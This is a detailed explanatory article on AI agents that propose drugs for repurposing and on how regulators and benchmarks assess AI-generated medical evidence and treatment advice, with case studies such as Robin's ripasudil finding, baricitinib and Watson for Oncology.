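Google's team described Co-Scientist in a preprint in February 2025 and published it in *Nature* in May 2026. In one test, they used it to look for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), an aggressive cancer of the white blood cells. Co-Scientist proposed candidates and ranked them by having its agents criticise and compare one another's ideas. Experts then chose the most promising candidates, and the team tested five of the drugs in the laboratory. Three of the five were active against AML cells, according to the American Association for Cancer Research's *Eye on AI* (2026).

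The three drugs were binimetinib, for melanoma; pacritinib, for a bone-marrow cancer; and cerivastatin, which lowers cholesterol. The team exposed leukaemia cells to each drug at a range of concentrations and measured how many survived. Researchers usually summarise such an experiment with the IC50, here the concentration that halves cell survival relative to untreated cells. Binimetinib's IC50 was as low as 7 nanomolar, and Google's team considers the active concentrations achievable in patients.

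Three out of five is hard to interpret without knowing how many drugs chosen some other way would have passed. Drugs that block growth signals in one cancer often kill cells from another cancer in a dish. Maiti and colleagues had already given binimetinib to people with one genetic form of AML in a small trial published in 2019, and very few responded. Bayer withdrew cerivastatin in 2001 after patients died of muscle breakdown, so its safety record is a reason against using it.

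Google's team also asked for candidates with no earlier evidence in AML. The best of these, KIRA6, had an IC50 of about 13 nanomolar in one AML cell line and several hundred nanomolar in two others. KIRA6 is an unapproved research compound without the record of use in people that makes repurposing attractive, so it would need the same early safety work as a new drug.

Specialists chose which of Co-Scientist's hypotheses to test, so the three successes out of five reflect their judgment as well as the system's, and don't show how the hypotheses they passed over would have performed. Futurism quotes an interview about the early announcement in which the pathologist Favia Dubyk said the results were too vague for any "legitimate scientist" to take seriously. Google's team makes a limited claim about treatment in the *Nature* version. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026),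 a press release for the journal, the team accepts that the drugs would need rigorous preclinical and clinical testing.

### A small comparison in liver fibrosis

The test of Co-Scientist's drug suggestions for liver fibrosis, scarring that can eventually stop the organ working, included something closer to a baseline. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that the researcher Gary Peltz tested three drugs suggested by Co-Scientist and two he chose himself on organoids, which are small clusters of human liver cells grown in the laboratory. Peltz's two drugs had no benefit, while two of Co-Scientist's three blocked fibrosis and helped liver cells regenerate. One of those two, the cancer drug vorinostat, blocked 91% of a damage response that can lead to scarring.

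The comparison is welcome, but five drugs is a very small sample. If two of the five would have worked no matter who chose them, there is a 3 in 10 chance that both would be among Co-Scientist's three by luck.

Scientists also disagree about whether the suggestions were new. Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics told *New Scientist* that all the drugs were "well established to be antifibrotic". Google DeepMind says that only a handful of papers had linked one of the two successful drugs to liver fibrosis. *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, the paper on the work, says Co-Scientist found hidden connections and generated novel hypotheses. Even a handful of papers is prior evidence, so the success shows that Co-Scientist can find and combine published results, but it is weaker evidence that Co-Scientist can predict what nobody has reported.

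### Robin and ripasudil

*Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name, from the nonprofit FutureHouse, that also analyses experimental results. Its input was the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration (dry AMD), which gradually destroys central vision. Robin read 151 papers and proposed ten possible disease mechanisms. Its top choice concerned the retinal pigment epithelium (RPE), a layer of cells that supports the eye's light-sensing cells and clears away their debris by engulfing it. Robin proposed looking for drugs that make RPE cells engulf more debris.

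It then reviewed about 400 more papers and listed 30 existing drugs or compounds. A second language model acted as a judge, ranking the list by comparing candidates in pairs. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten were also in the experts' top ten. When the same pair came up twice, the judge made the same choice 88% of the time, compared with 61% for the experts. Neither the overlap nor the consistency shows that the choices were right. The team had used experts' comparisons to write the judge's instructions, which may explain some of the agreement.

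Human researchers then tested the top five entries on the list, but they changed the experiment. Robin had suggested feeding the RPE cells fragments of light-sensing cells, which they engulf in the eye. The researchers instead used particles of *E. coli* bacteria that glow once a cell has swallowed them, because these were available. *A Human Retinal Pigment Epithelium-Based Screening Platform* (Schreiter, Vafia and colleagues, 2020) had already reported a screen with the natural fragments, so the more realistic test was possible. Cells may take up the two kinds of particle differently.

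One of the five, Y-27632, increased engulfing. This laboratory compound blocks rho kinase (ROCK), an enzyme that helps control a cell's internal skeleton. The researchers followed Robin's recommendation to measure gene activity in the treated cells, and Robin's data-analysis agent, Finch, found that the gene *ABCA1* had become three times as active. *ABCA1* makes a pump that removes cholesterol and other fats from cells, which makes it a plausible lead for dry AMD, but the experiment didn't test whether the pump affects the disease.

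Robin proposed more drugs in a second round, and the researchers tested ten. The strongest was ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which Japan approved for glaucoma in 2014, according to *The Application of Rho Kinase Inhibitors in the Management of Glaucoma*. The researchers treated ARPE-19 cells, a standard laboratory line of human RPE cells, with 100 micromolar ripasudil for an hour, then added the particles and measured the glow three hours later. Control cells received 0.5% DMSO, a common solvent, with no drug.

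Finch calculated that ripasudil had increased engulfing 7.5-fold (a 650% increase), while a human scientist analysing the same experiment got 1.75-fold (75%). Ghareeb and colleagues give Finch's figure in the main text with the human one in brackets after it. They describe the two methods as similar, except that the human also subtracted the background signal, which was small. This can't explain the gap, because subtracting the same background from treated and untreated cells makes any ratio above one larger, so it should have raised the human's figure. The difference probably lies in which cells each analysis counted, which the team acknowledges can affect the conclusions. Finch can run an analysis ten times and combine the answers, but all ten runs may share the same mistake.

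The doses also make some results hard to interpret. For each drug, the team looked up the concentrations that earlier studies had used on cells and, where these differed, chose the highest. They tested ripasudil at 100 micromolar and Y-27632 at 20, so the claim that ripasudil "outperformed" Y-27632 compares unequal doses. The team says that a firm comparison would need more doses and longer exposure. The dose list also gives siponimod, a multiple sclerosis drug, at 10 millimolar, which is 10,000 times the concentration of fingolimod, a drug that acts on some of the same receptors. This figure may be a misprint. If it is correct, a negative result for siponimod would mean very little, because so high a dose could easily poison the cells.

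Ripasudil's approval as an eye drop is an advantage, but it doesn't establish the right dose for the new use. The Japanese drops contain 0.4% ripasudil, or about 12 millimolar, over a hundred times the concentration in the cell test. They treat pressure at the front of the eye, while the RPE is at the back, and the cell test can't show how much of the drug would get there. Three hours of engulfing by cultured cells also can't show whether ripasudil would slow a disease that develops over years.

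Ghareeb and colleagues state in their abstract that they "were able to identify a novel treatment" and that Robin produced all the hypotheses, experimental plans and data analyses in the main text. However, people chose the disease, changed the experiment, did the laboratory work, prepared the raw gene data and wrote the prompts that Finch relied on heavily. Robin also had limited freedom, because it called its tools in the same order so consistently that the team replaced its planning with a fixed program. Robin still made substantial contributions, namely the mechanism, the type of test and the drug.

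### Whether ripasudil was a new idea

Ghareeb and colleagues claim only that Robin was the first to propose ROCK blockers for dry AMD because of their effect on engulfing. They accept that other researchers had suggested these drugs for wet AMD, in which abnormal blood vessels grow under the retina. But Robin's literature search had turned up a paper in which the ROCK blocker Y-27632 improved engulfing by RPE cells from human donors.

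Ripasudil had also been studied in this field before. *Ripasudil alleviated the inflammation of RPE cells by targeting the miR-136-5p/ROCK/NLRP3 pathway* had tested it on the same type of cell and linked inflammation in those cells to AMD. *The interplay of autophagy and oxidative stress*, a review of retinal degenerative diseases, also covers ripasudil, but for glaucoma and the protection of nerve fibres.

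Robin seems to have combined published findings in a way that nobody quite had before, which is a modest but useful novelty. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) describes the hypotheses from both Robin and Co-Scientist as "largely straightforward". Such hypotheses are easy to test. But Robin's search included a paper showing that another ROCK blocker has the same effect as the one it suggested, so this success is weak evidence that Robin can predict drug effects.

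### Hydroxychloroquine and the limits of cell tests

During the COVID-19 pandemic, laboratories tested thousands of existing drugs on infected cells, and many appeared to stop the virus. *Drug-induced phospholipidosis confounds drug repurposing for SARS-CoV-2* (Tummino et al., 2021) found that many of these results had the same uninteresting cause. Drugs whose molecules have a greasy part and a positively charged part tend to collect in the cell's recycling compartments, where they cause a build-up of phospholipids, the fats that form cell membranes. This build-up, called phospholipidosis, can hinder a virus that relies on the cell's membranes, whatever protein the drug is supposed to act on.

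The team tested 23 drugs of this type, including hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug. The more phospholipidosis a drug caused, the more it suppressed the virus. Drugs that acted on the same proteins without causing phospholipidosis did not suppress the virus. In infected mice, several drugs that had seemed promising in cells had little effect on the virus.

A second test normally removes many false leads, but another laboratory running the same kind of cell screen would have found the same false antivirals. A better check is to measure phospholipidosis at the concentration that seems to work, or to test a chemically different drug that acts on the same protein. Such a check would matter for ChatDRex's Huntington's list, because fluoxetine, ranked second, is known to cause phospholipidosis.

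Maisonnasse and colleagues (2020) later gave hydroxychloroquine to infected macaques and found no effect on the virus. In patient records, however, the drug looked effective. At the Henry Ford hospitals in Detroit, 13.5% of patients who received hydroxychloroquine alone died, compared with 26.4% of those who received neither it nor the antibiotic azithromycin. But doctors had also given steroids much more often to the hydroxychloroquine group, and steroids reduce deaths in severe COVID-19. Researchers can adjust for differences that appear in the records, but they can never be certain that they have found them all.

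Random assignment deals with this by making the groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody recorded. In RECOVERY, a large British trial, 27.0% of patients assigned to hydroxychloroquine died within 28 days, compared with 25.0% of those assigned to usual care. The difference could have been due to chance, but the trial ruled out a benefit close to the size that the Detroit records had suggested.

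### Baricitinib, from a search to randomised trials

Baricitinib is an arthritis drug that reduces inflammation by blocking enzymes called Janus kinases. In February 2020, Richardson and colleagues at the company BenevolentAI and Imperial College London proposed it for COVID-19 in a letter to *The Lancet*. People directed the search, which long predated LLM agents. They used a knowledge graph to look for drugs that block AAK1, a protein that helps viruses enter cells. The graph held 378 such compounds, of which 47 were approved medicines and six blocked AAK1 strongly. The researchers favoured baricitinib because an ordinary dose should block AAK1, while some of the others had serious side effects. They suggested it might reduce both infection of cells and inflammation.

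The evidence is stronger for the part of that reasoning about inflammation. Hoang and colleagues (2021) treated infected macaques with baricitinib and found less inflammation in the lungs but no reduction in virus. If researchers had judged the drug only by its effect on the virus, they might have dropped it.

Three large randomised trials tested baricitinib in patients hospitalised with COVID-19. In ACTT-2, all 1,033 patients received the antiviral remdesivir, and those who also received baricitinib recovered in a median of seven days instead of eight. COV-BARRIER, with 1,525 patients, missed its main goal of showing that fewer patients got worse or died with baricitinib. However, 8% of patients died with baricitinib and 13% with placebo. Deaths alone were not the trial's main outcome, so this result needed confirmation. RECOVERY, with 8,156 patients, confirmed that fewer patients died with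 baricitinib (12%) than without it (14%).

The benefit was therefore real but smaller than COV-BARRIER alone suggested. One successful drug doesn't establish how often this kind of search succeeds, because it leaves out the drugs that were suggested in the same way and failed. In May 2022, the FDA approved baricitinib for certain adults in hospital with COVID-19 based on evidence from randomised trials, regardless of how the drug was first suggested.

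## What medicines regulators ask of AI-generated evidence

The FDA could approve baricitinib for COVID-19 without examining the knowledge graph used to identify it as a candidate. Regulators examine an AI system more closely when its output becomes part of the evidence, for example when a model predicts a drug's toxicity in place of an animal study.

The FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) covers AI output that supports a regulatory decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. These decisions include the FDA's own rulings and steps a company takes to comply with FDA rules, such as applying to test a drug in people or controlling quality in a factory. The draft applies to nonclinical (laboratory and animal) studies, clinical trials, manufacturing and safety monitoring after approval.

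The FDA's recommendations do not cover drug discovery. They also exclude office work, such as drafting a submission, if it does not affect patients' safety, the drug's quality or the reliability of a study. A laboratory can therefore use an agent like ChatDRex to choose drugs for testing without following the recommendations. They do apply if a company uses an agent's analysis of the cell experiments to support an application to start a trial. Robin's data-analysis agent and a human analyst got very different results for ripasudil from the same experiment, and a gap like that in an application to the FDA could affect whether people take the drug.

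### The FDA's seven steps

The FDA wants companies to establish a model's credibility, which it defines as evidence-based trust in the model's performance for a particular context of use. It sets out seven steps and illustrates the first three with an invented product, Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. Some were found to be at low risk, so the sponsor (the company or person responsible for the trial) wants to use an AI model to identify those who can go home.

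Step 1 is to define the question of interest, which here is which participants can safely go without hospital monitoring. Step 2 is to define the context of use. The model will predict each participant's risk from laboratory values and other measurements taken at the start, and its prediction alone will determine where that person is monitored.

Step 3 is to assess model risk, which combines two ratings. Model influence is the weight of the model's output relative to the other evidence behind the decision. Decision consequence is the severity and probability of the harm that a wrong decision could cause. Drug A's model risk is high because both ratings are high. Nothing else informs the decision, and a participant wrongly sent home because of the model's output could have the reaction far from treatment.

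In a manufacturing example, a camera system checks the fill level of every vial of an injectable drug. A wrong volume could lead to dosing errors, so the consequence is high. But the factory also measures the volume in a sample of vials from each batch, so the model's influence is low and the model risk is medium. The FDA tells sponsors to rate the consequence from the question alone, ignoring how they use the model, so having someone review the output can lower the model's influence but not the consequence rating.

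In step 4, the sponsor plans how to show that the model is good enough. The plan describes the model, its data, its training and its evaluation on separate test data, with confidence intervals for every performance figure. If a person will work with the model, the evaluation should cover the two together. The FDA expects stricter acceptance criteria and more detail for high-risk models, and encourages sponsors to discuss the plan with the agency before carrying it out. Sponsors then carry out the plan in step 5 and report the results, including any departures from the plan, in step 6.

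Step 7 is to decide whether the model is adequate for its context of use. If it isn't, the sponsor can rely less on the model by adding other evidence, test it more rigorously, give it more development data, add safeguards, change the modelling approach, or revise or abandon the use.

The FDA's example of Drug A stops at step 3, but a sponsor could begin by running the model while all participants still stay in hospital. Suppose the model labels 300 participants low-risk and none of them has the reaction. The true rate among such people could still be as high as 1%, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. Whether a 1% chance of a life-threatening reaction at home is acceptable depends on the drug and on how quickly help could arrive, so it cannot be decided from performance figures alone.

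Step 4 is difficult for sponsors who use LLM agents, because the FDA asks those who start from a pre-trained model to specify the data used to train it. A company that rents a commercial language model usually can't do this. It also can't easily show that its test cases were absent from that data. The FDA qualifies these requests with "as applicable" and gives no separate advice on language models. A sponsor could test the agent on cases that arose after the model's training ended, or rely on other evidence so that the agent has little influence on the conclusion.

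### A repurposing agent in two roles: the author's application

The FDA has not published an example about a drug-repurposing agent, so this application of its first three steps is the author's own. Suppose a company uses one agent to choose drugs for a Huntington's disease cell assay (a laboratory test on cultured cells), and later to choose participants for a trial of one of those drugs, atomoxetine.

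For the assay, the question of interest is which ten of about 100 candidates to test first. The agent ranks them using a knowledge graph and published papers, a chemist confirms that the names match the database entries, and the laboratory tests the top ten. The agent's influence is high because its ranking alone decides which drugs get tested. The consequence of a wrong choice is low because it wastes laboratory work but puts no patient at risk. The FDA draft would not apply to this use because it is drug discovery.

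For the trial, the question is who can safely take atomoxetine. The drug can raise blood pressure and heart rate, and its US label rules out its use in patients with severe heart disease. Fluoxetine, which some people with Huntington's take for depression, slows the breakdown of atomoxetine and so raises its level in the blood. If the agent misses severe heart disease or fluoxetine use in a patient's record, that patient could be seriously harmed, so the consequence of a wrong decision is high. If the agent alone decides who enrols, its influence is also high, and so is the model risk.

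A doctor who reads every record before enrolment would reduce the agent's influence, much as the sample measurements do for the vials. The doctor has to read the record rather than the agent's summary, which would omit any heart condition the agent overlooked. Checking only the people the agent accepted would protect them but would not reveal whom it had wrongly excluded. Those exclusions could leave doctors with little evidence from the trial about patients who take several medicines.

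| Decision | Other evidence | Model influence | Decision consequence | Model risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can go home after Drug A (FDA) | None | High | High | High |
| Whether vials are correctly filled (FDA) | Separate measurement of a sample | Low | High | Medium |
| Which drugs to test on cells (author) | None on which drugs to prefer | High | Low | Low or medium |
| Who can join the atomoxetine trial, agent alone (author) | None | High | High | High |
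| Who can join the trial, with a doctor's review (author) | Doctor's own reading of every record | Low | High | Medium |

The third rating is uncertain because neither of the FDA's examples combines high influence with low consequence. A company might also argue that the trial role is out of scope because an agent that only finds possible participants for staff to screen is doing office work. That argument is weak if staff tend to accept whatever the agent suggests. The FDA invites companies to ask early if they are unsure.

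### The status of the FDA draft

The FDA appears not to have finalised the guidance by December 2026. Its web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still listed it as a draft in June 2026. The FDA says the draft drew on more than 500 submissions with AI components that its drug centre received between 2016 and 2023.

Even a final version would contain only recommendations, so companies could take another approach that met the underlying laws. Those laws already apply to them whether or not they use AI. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) describes a warning letter that the FDA sent in April 2026 to a drug manufacturer that had used AI-generated specifications and production records without adequate review by its quality unit. The FDA cited an existing manufacturing regulation and didn't need a rule about AI.

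It is hard to say when the FDA will finalise the 2025 draft. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that the agency's commissioner and chief AI officer had both left by July. Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft lists as a contact for questions, told Bilodeau it was "unclear now" who leads the agency's work on AI. According to Eglovitch (2026), in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*, the FDA's drug centre plans further guidance on software assurance for AI systems in manufacturing and clinical investigations, but it is not bound by that plan.

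A final version may also have a different title, because under a presidential order of September 2026 the FDA now writes "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in new documents. FDA (2026) explains that existing guidance remains as written and that the order creates no new requirements for companies.

### The joint principles and the EMA's reflection paper

In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the European Union, published ten principles for using AI to generate evidence about drugs. The EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) describes each in a sentence or two.

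The first five principles deal mainly with how a company sets up its use of AI. The system should reflect ethical, human-centred values (1), with testing and oversight in proportion to its risk (2). It should meet the relevant legal and technical standards (3) and have a clear context of use (4), and the people responsible should include experts in the technology and in its use (5). The other five concern the system and its upkeep. Companies should document where data came from and how they processed it (6), follow sound design and software practices (7), and test the complete system together with the people who work with it (8). They should also monitor the system on a schedule (9) and explain its performance and limits in plain language (10).

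The sixth and eighth principles are particularly relevant to agents. Under the sixth, documentation has to trace data back to the original database, because a log of everything an agent received would not show that ToolUniverse had dropped ClinVar's mark for which submissions count. Testing the complete system, the eighth principle, means testing the language model, tools, connecting code and human reviewer together, so a good score for the language model alone would not be enough.

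The principles contain no pass marks, and the agencies present them as a basis for later standards, so they create no binding duties. A lawyer quoted in *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers* (Al-Faruque, 2026) said companies were already building many of the points into their own controls. Like the FDA draft, the principles list the nonclinical, clinical, manufacturing and post-marketing phases but not discovery.

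In its 2024 reflection paper on AI in the life cycle of medicines, a non-binding statement of its current thinking, the EMA describes discovery as low-risk from a regulatory perspective, because a poor model mostly harms the company that relies on it. If the results form part of the evidence for regulatory review, however, the company should follow the principles for nonclinical development. In practice this is close to the FDA's position, but the EMA makes it clearer that companies may later need a proper record of their discovery work.

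The paper is stricter about late-stage trials, where a model's output can determine whether a medicine reaches the market. The EMA expects the company to lock the model and its data processing before anyone learns which patients received which treatment, and it does not accept a model that keeps learning during the trial. It also asks for tests on data collected after the model was developed. For a language model, these tests would also guard against leakage.

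More detailed European guidance on AI in clinical development was still at the concept paper stage in June 2026, with completion planned for 2027, according to meeting notes from the EMA (2026).

### Annex 22 and language models in manufacturing

European regulators have proposed stricter limits on language models in drug manufacturing. In July 2025, the European Commission published Annex 22, a draft annex on AI to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules meant to ensure that every batch of a medicine has the right quality. As Drapeau explains, the draft covers only models that are static, meaning they do not change during use, and deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output. It excludes generative AI and language models and states that "such models should not be used in critical GMP applications", which are those that affect patient safety,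 product quality or data integrity. Language models could still do less critical work if qualified staff took responsibility for checking the output.

The draft does not mention agents, but this exclusion would cover agents built on language models. Even without the sentence about language models, the draft would exclude many agents, including Mozi, because they are not deterministic.

Drapeau argues that several of the draft's controls would be hard to apply to language models in any case. Manufacturers would have to keep test data strictly apart from training data, but they can't verify this separation for a model that somebody else trained. They would have to set a confidence level below which the model gives no answer, but a language model can assign a high probability to a false sentence. They would also have to control every change to the model, but a supplier may update a hosted model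 without telling its customers. The last problem seems the easiest to solve, since a contract can require fixed versions and notice of changes.

Industry groups want regulators to drop the exclusion of generative AI from critical manufacturing. ISPE, a professional society for pharmaceutical engineering, asked regulators to allow it if companies evaluate it rigorously and keep it under control. In response to these objections, the EMA held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. The event page, *Good manufacturing practice*, lists the questions the EMA put to experts, including whether guardrails can reliably catch invented data and whether generative AI should be barred from some critical decisions regardless of safeguards.

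Annex 22 remains a draft as of December 2026. The EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting give early 2027 as the expected publication date. Until then, its exclusion of language models is a proposal, and the workshop suggests that it could change. Manufacturers must still follow the existing GMP rules.

### The case for and against regulating discovery

The main reason not to regulate the use of AI in drug discovery is that a drug's origin has no bearing on whether it works. Regulators have never vetted the hunches or lucky observations behind new medicines. Before a new molecule is given to people in the United States, the sponsor must submit laboratory and animal data on its safety to the FDA, and trials then test it in stages. Most bad leads fail during this testing, at the sponsor's expense.

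Earlier regulation would also create a lot of work for regulators and laboratories. Few candidates reach a regulator, so officials would spend much of their time on models whose suggestions were later dropped. Reviews would soon be out of date because the tools change quickly. ToolUniverse, for example, grew more than fourfold in nine months. University laboratories would find the paperwork hardest to manage, and some work on rare diseases that companies neglect.

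This argument holds only if a drug is tested for the suggested use before patients receive it, and off-label prescribing can bypass that step. Prescriptions for hydroxychloroquine surged in the United States in March 2020, months before the RECOVERY trial found no benefit. People had proposed hydroxychloroquine, but an agent's ranking could lead to a similar surge.

However, extending the FDA draft to discovery would do little to prevent this. The draft is for companies and others who produce evidence for regulatory decisions, and a doctor who prescribes off-label doesn't need to submit any. Device law and journals' requirements for published claims address the problem more directly.

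Wasted trials give regulators a stronger reason to act earlier. A trial can reject a useless drug, but only after using up money and patients' time. If every drug flagged by the tool in the earlier example went straight into a trial, about twelve would fail for each one that succeeded. An analysis by the news site STAT in July 2020 found that one in six of more than 1,200 COVID-19 trials was studying hydroxychloroquine or the related drug chloroquine. Many of the patients in those trials could have helped to test other treatments.

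The FDA may not see such a trial before it starts. US rules exempt some studies of marketed drugs from the usual application. Among other conditions, the study must not be meant to support a new approved use or a change in advertising, and must not significantly increase the risk to participants. An ethics committee must still approve it. A university could therefore start a small trial of atomoxetine for Huntington's disease with only that committee examining why it chose the drug.

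The first participants in a trial also face risks before its results can rule out an unsafe drug. A repurposed drug's safety record may not hold for a new dose or disease. New molecules have laboratory and animal data, and the FDA draft already covers AI predictions that support or replace those data. This leaves a narrower gap in the draft's coverage, for decisions made during discovery that shape later safety tests. For example, Roche's system for drafting safety assessments sometimes picked the wrong version of an animal protein. If nobody corrected such a mistake, the company might test a drug in an animal whose protein responds differently from the human one and get a falsely reassuring result. It is unclear whether the FDA would treat such an assessment as discovery or as nonclinical evidence.

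Licensing every discovery model would cost a lot and still miss off-label prescribing. A narrow requirement that applies when a candidate is first tested in people for a new use is easier to justify. Whoever proposes the trial would tell the regulator or ethics committee which system suggested the drug, what evidence supports it independently of that system, and how many other candidates the laboratory tested. That number matters because the best of ten results is likely to overstate how good the drug is.

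Sponsors could object that they already have to justify a trial, and that a committee can't judge a proprietary model. The second point is right, so the committee should rely mostly on the independent evidence. It can tell when nothing but a network ranking supports a drug, even if it doesn't understand the ranking.

Europe could adopt a requirement like this before the United States does. A proposed EU law, the Biotech Act, would have the EMA develop guidance on AI throughout a medicine's life cycle, according to the EMA's June minutes. Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the law then, and EMA officials had not yet decided whether to write guidance for the nonclinical phase, the one closest to discovery.

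## How treatment advice is tested before clinical use

A system that gives treatment advice is harder to test than a single drug because its advice varies by patient, and researchers cannot run a trial of every answer. Instead, they test the system on many cases to see how good its advice is and, less often, whether patients do better when their clinicians receive it.

### From exam questions to real patients

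TxAgent's question about Prozac and Xolremdi would look different in each kind of test. A multiple-choice exam question states that the patient takes Prozac, so it tests whether a model can recall or look up the interaction between the two drugs. A written case describes the patient in a few paragraphs and requires a treatment plan. Prozac may be one of nine medicines, and the model has to identify it as relevant. In a simulated record, the agent has to find the prescription itself and may have to place an order.

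A retrospective study uses the records of real patients whose treatment is over, and usually compares the system's advice with what the doctors did. These records may lack details that the doctors forgot to write down. A prospective study runs the system on patients as they arrive, when important information may also be missing. For example, a patient may have stopped taking Prozac a month ago without telling anyone. A prospective study measures the effect on patients only if clinicians can act on the advice and researchers then follow up with the patients.

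A model that succeeds at one stage of testing may fail at the next because each stage adds new ways to fail. *ClinEnv* (2026) reports that MedQA, a widely used exam benchmark, has 12,723 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. *PhysicianBench* (2026) notes that such questions test recall and involve no tools, patient records or orders. Even a perfect score therefore wouldn't show that a model can open the right record.

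Giving doctors a strong model doesn't guarantee better answers. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reviews two randomised trials on written cases. In one, 50 physicians worked on diagnoses, and the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. In the other, 92 physicians planned care for five patients. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it and spent about two minutes longer on each case.

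### HealthBench and NOHARM

OpenAI's HealthBench consists of 5,000 health conversations. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries helped develop it. They wrote a scoring guide for each conversation, which adds points for what a good reply should contain and subtracts points for what it shouldn't. A language model scores the replies. When OpenAI released the benchmark in May 2025, its o3 model scored 60% and the older GPT-4o scored 32%. The best models outscored physicians who wrote their own replies.

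HealthBench scores fall by about a third when the test counts only the worst of several replies to the same conversation instead of the average. A patient gets only one reply, and it may be the bad one. HealthBench also covers much more than treatment, and a good score doesn't establish that the conversation would make anyone better off.

The NOHARM benchmark measures potential harm directly. To build it, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (*First, do NOHARM*, 2025) took real questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists, and altered details to protect the patients' identities. The benchmark has 100 cases in 10 specialties, plus 10 variants of each with changes that shouldn't affect the right advice. Eight language models proposed possible actions, good and bad, which the team condensed to 4,249. For a simple urinary infection, these might include ordering a urine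 test and prescribing an opioid for the pain. Three physicians then rated each action from 1 to 9.

Recommending an action rated 3 or lower is an error of commission, and leaving out an action rated 7 or higher is an error of omission. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

In tests that ran until June 2026, the team compared 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical references before answering. The systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of those errors were omissions. The team also scored a hypothetical adviser who recommends nothing, and found that this silence could cause severe harm in 37% of cases. Counting only bad recommendations would therefore make a cautious system that says little look safe.

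These rates describe what could happen if a doctor treated the advice as a complete plan and followed it exactly. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might well add unprompted, and the automatic grader often marked an action as missing when the answer only implied it. However, the scores may also overstate performance, because a necessary action that none of the eight models suggested could be absent from the list, and a system would then lose no points for omitting it.

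The clinical search tools made the fewest severe errors, but this ranking may not hold elsewhere. CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study* describes a 2026 *Nature Medicine* paper in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 beat two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, on every evaluation. A hospital choosing between products would do better to test them on cases like its own than to rely on either ranking.

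Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study in which 101 generalist physicians each wrote plans for six of the cases. No patient received any of these plans. The physicians scored higher with GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources alone. Those using GPT-5.4 still scored lower than many AI systems did unaided, partly because they left out good suggestions from the model.

### Simulated records in MedAgentBench

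*MedAgentBench* (2025) tests whether an agent can work with a patient's record. Clinicians wrote its 300 tasks, such as finding a laboratory result or ordering a medicine. The tasks use a simulated hospital system with more than 700,000 entries and 100 profiles taken from real patients, with identifying details removed. An agent reads and changes the records by sending structured requests of the kind real hospital software accepts, and has at most eight rounds to finish each task.

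The comparison included 12 language models but no clinicians. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed about 70% of the tasks. This result is from early 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since.

*Medmarks* (2026) describes a second version with a better prompt, built-in tools for calculation and formatting, and a memory that adds an instruction after each failure. The memory makes a high score harder to interpret, because an agent that has learned from its failures on these tasks has adapted to one artificial hospital, and another hospital may name its tests differently or store doses in other units. The benchmark also specifies what the agent should do. For example, one task requires the agent to follow a rule for replacing potassium, which tests whether it can carry out an instruction correctly but not whether potassium was the right treatment.

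### An oncology agent and the lesson of Watson

*Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making* (Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent much closer to the ones in drug discovery. GPT-4 planned the work and called other programs. Some predicted genetic features of a tumour from microscope images, one outlined tumours on scans, and others searched PubMed and OncoKB, a database of cancer mutations and the drugs that target them.

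The team tested the agent on 20 cases of digestive-system cancers, and four experts assessed the answers without knowing how they had been produced. *A Review of Multi-Agent AI Systems for Biological and Clinical Data Analysis* reports the results. The agent made 56 of the 64 required tool calls. The experts judged 223 of its 245 statements correct (91%), or about one faulty statement per case. The agent also supplied 95 of the 109 points that experts had said a good answer needed, while GPT-4 without tools supplied 33. About a quarter of the agent's citations were wrong.

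The tools clearly helped, since the gain from 33 points to 95 is far too large to be luck. But there were only 20 cases, and *Agentic systems in computational pathology* points out that they were simulated. The 245 statements don't make the sample much bigger, because one misread scan can affect every statement about that patient.

Testing treatment advice on more real patients doesn't show that it is safe if the only measure is agreement with doctors. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which predates large language models, is the best-known example. In 2018 Somashekhar and colleagues reported that its advice agreed with that of a panel of cancer specialists in Bengaluru for 93% of 638 breast cancers. That year, STAT published extracts from internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. In one invented case, the patient was bleeding severely and Watson suggested a drug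 that can cause serious bleeding. According to STAT, IBM and its partner hospital had trained the system on a small number of invented cases instead of real patients' records.

A system's agreement with doctors doesn't prove its advice is right, since both could be wrong, and when they disagree, either could be right. A high percentage of agreement also doesn't show what happened in the remaining cases. *Clinical evaluation of large language model recommendations in melanoma* improves on this method by having experts rate each recommendation for its practicality and fit with guidelines. ChatGPT-5 Thinking had the best ratings of four models, but the study did not check the recommendations against patients' later outcomes.

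### AI Consult and clinicians' errors

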